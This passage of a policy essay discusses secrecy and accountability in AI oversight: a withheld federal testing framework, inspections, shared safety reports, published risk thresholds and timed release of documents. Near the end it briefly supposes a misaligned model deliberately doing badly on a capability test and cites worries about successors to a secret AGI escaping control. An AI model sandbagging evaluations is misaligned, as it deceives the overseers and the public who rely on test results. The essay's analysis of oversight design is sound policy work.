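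The government hadn't published the framework by October. Conner points out that the public didn't know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If officials published the exact questions they use to test whether a model can help make a weapon, a developer could train the model to fail them, and a terrorist might learn what to ask. But officials could disclose which models need testing, who makes the decision and how a company can appeal, without revealing any of the questions. Under Dennis Thompson's proposed standard, citizens should be able to debate such rules even when the details have to stay hidden.

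*AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking and accountability. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) is more hopeful, arguing that the order provides the basis for a workable system but should have made that system mandatory. Both can be right, since testing before release is sensible, but it is hard to know whether officials are applying a standard fairly when the standard is hidden.

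Unequal treatment of AI companies is a concern. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), the policy researcher Adam Thierer worries about what happens to companies out of political favour, and suggests that the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic". The government may have had good security reasons for acting against Anthropic's models, but without published criteria, outsiders can't check whether it would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

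Federal secrecy could also limit what companies must disclose to states. California's SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a testing agreement were a contract and forbade a company to discuss a model's dangers, the company could argue that it no longer had to report them to California. The public might then see neither the report nor the contract.

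### Secret details, accountable decisions

Governments can check a company's secrets without publishing them. The most direct way is to send inspectors with security clearances to read internal documents, question staff and test unreleased models. The inspectors could then tell the public whether the company had kept its promises without revealing how its models work. The proposed federal audits and New York's licensed auditors would both be steps toward such inspections.

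Inspections are limited by what inspectors are allowed to see. Suppose a company has 20 internal risk assessments, one of which is alarming. An inspector who picks five at random has a 25% chance of reading the alarming one, but no chance if the company leaves it off the list. Inspectors may also hope to work for the companies they inspect, and auditors have a reason to be lenient when the company pays them and can replace them. A government that issues security clearances to inspectors can deny them to its critics.

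Confidential inspection can fail even when inspectors find many of the problems. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved warnings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. Depositors and journalists couldn't read the warnings, so they couldn't put pressure on the bank or its supervisors. New York has assigned its AI reports to a financial regulator that also does much of its work in confidence.

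Sharing confidential safety reports among several offices makes it harder for one of them to ignore a warning. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange these reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. An official in one state might then notice a danger that another had missed. But each new reader could also leak the reports, and spies would have good reason to attack a platform that held every state's reports.

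Governments can also publish the criteria for a decision in advance and keep only the evidence secret. For example, a rule might require a company to stop using a model internally once the model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack unaided. Everyone could debate the rule, and inspectors could confirm whether the model had reached the threshold. However, a precise threshold encourages companies to stay just below it. A company might split one risky project into two, or avoid running the test that would trigger the rule. A misaligned model might also deliberately do badly on the test. Kokotajlo's plan has the same problem, because a company reaches his trigger only if it runs the tests honestly.

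Timed release keeps a document secret for a fixed period and then publishes it, so that officials and executives know the public will eventually judge them. The document's owner can make any later rewriting detectable by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint on the first day. This is a short code that would no longer match if a single word changed, and it reveals nothing about the content. However, it doesn't prove that the original document was honest, and it doesn't help if nobody wrote the worrying part down.

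The length of the delay is the hardest part to get right. Physicists who withheld papers on fission in 1940 could wait until 1946 for their credit, but AI moves much faster. If California publishes its incident figures every January, an incident from this February may not reach the public for eleven months, and then only as part of an anonymous total. Kokotajlo thinks a company might use AGI in secret for only some months before its successors were beyond anyone's control. A delay long enough to protect a capability insight could therefore last until it is too late for the public to object, so the public may need to learn that a company has such a system long before it learns how the system works.
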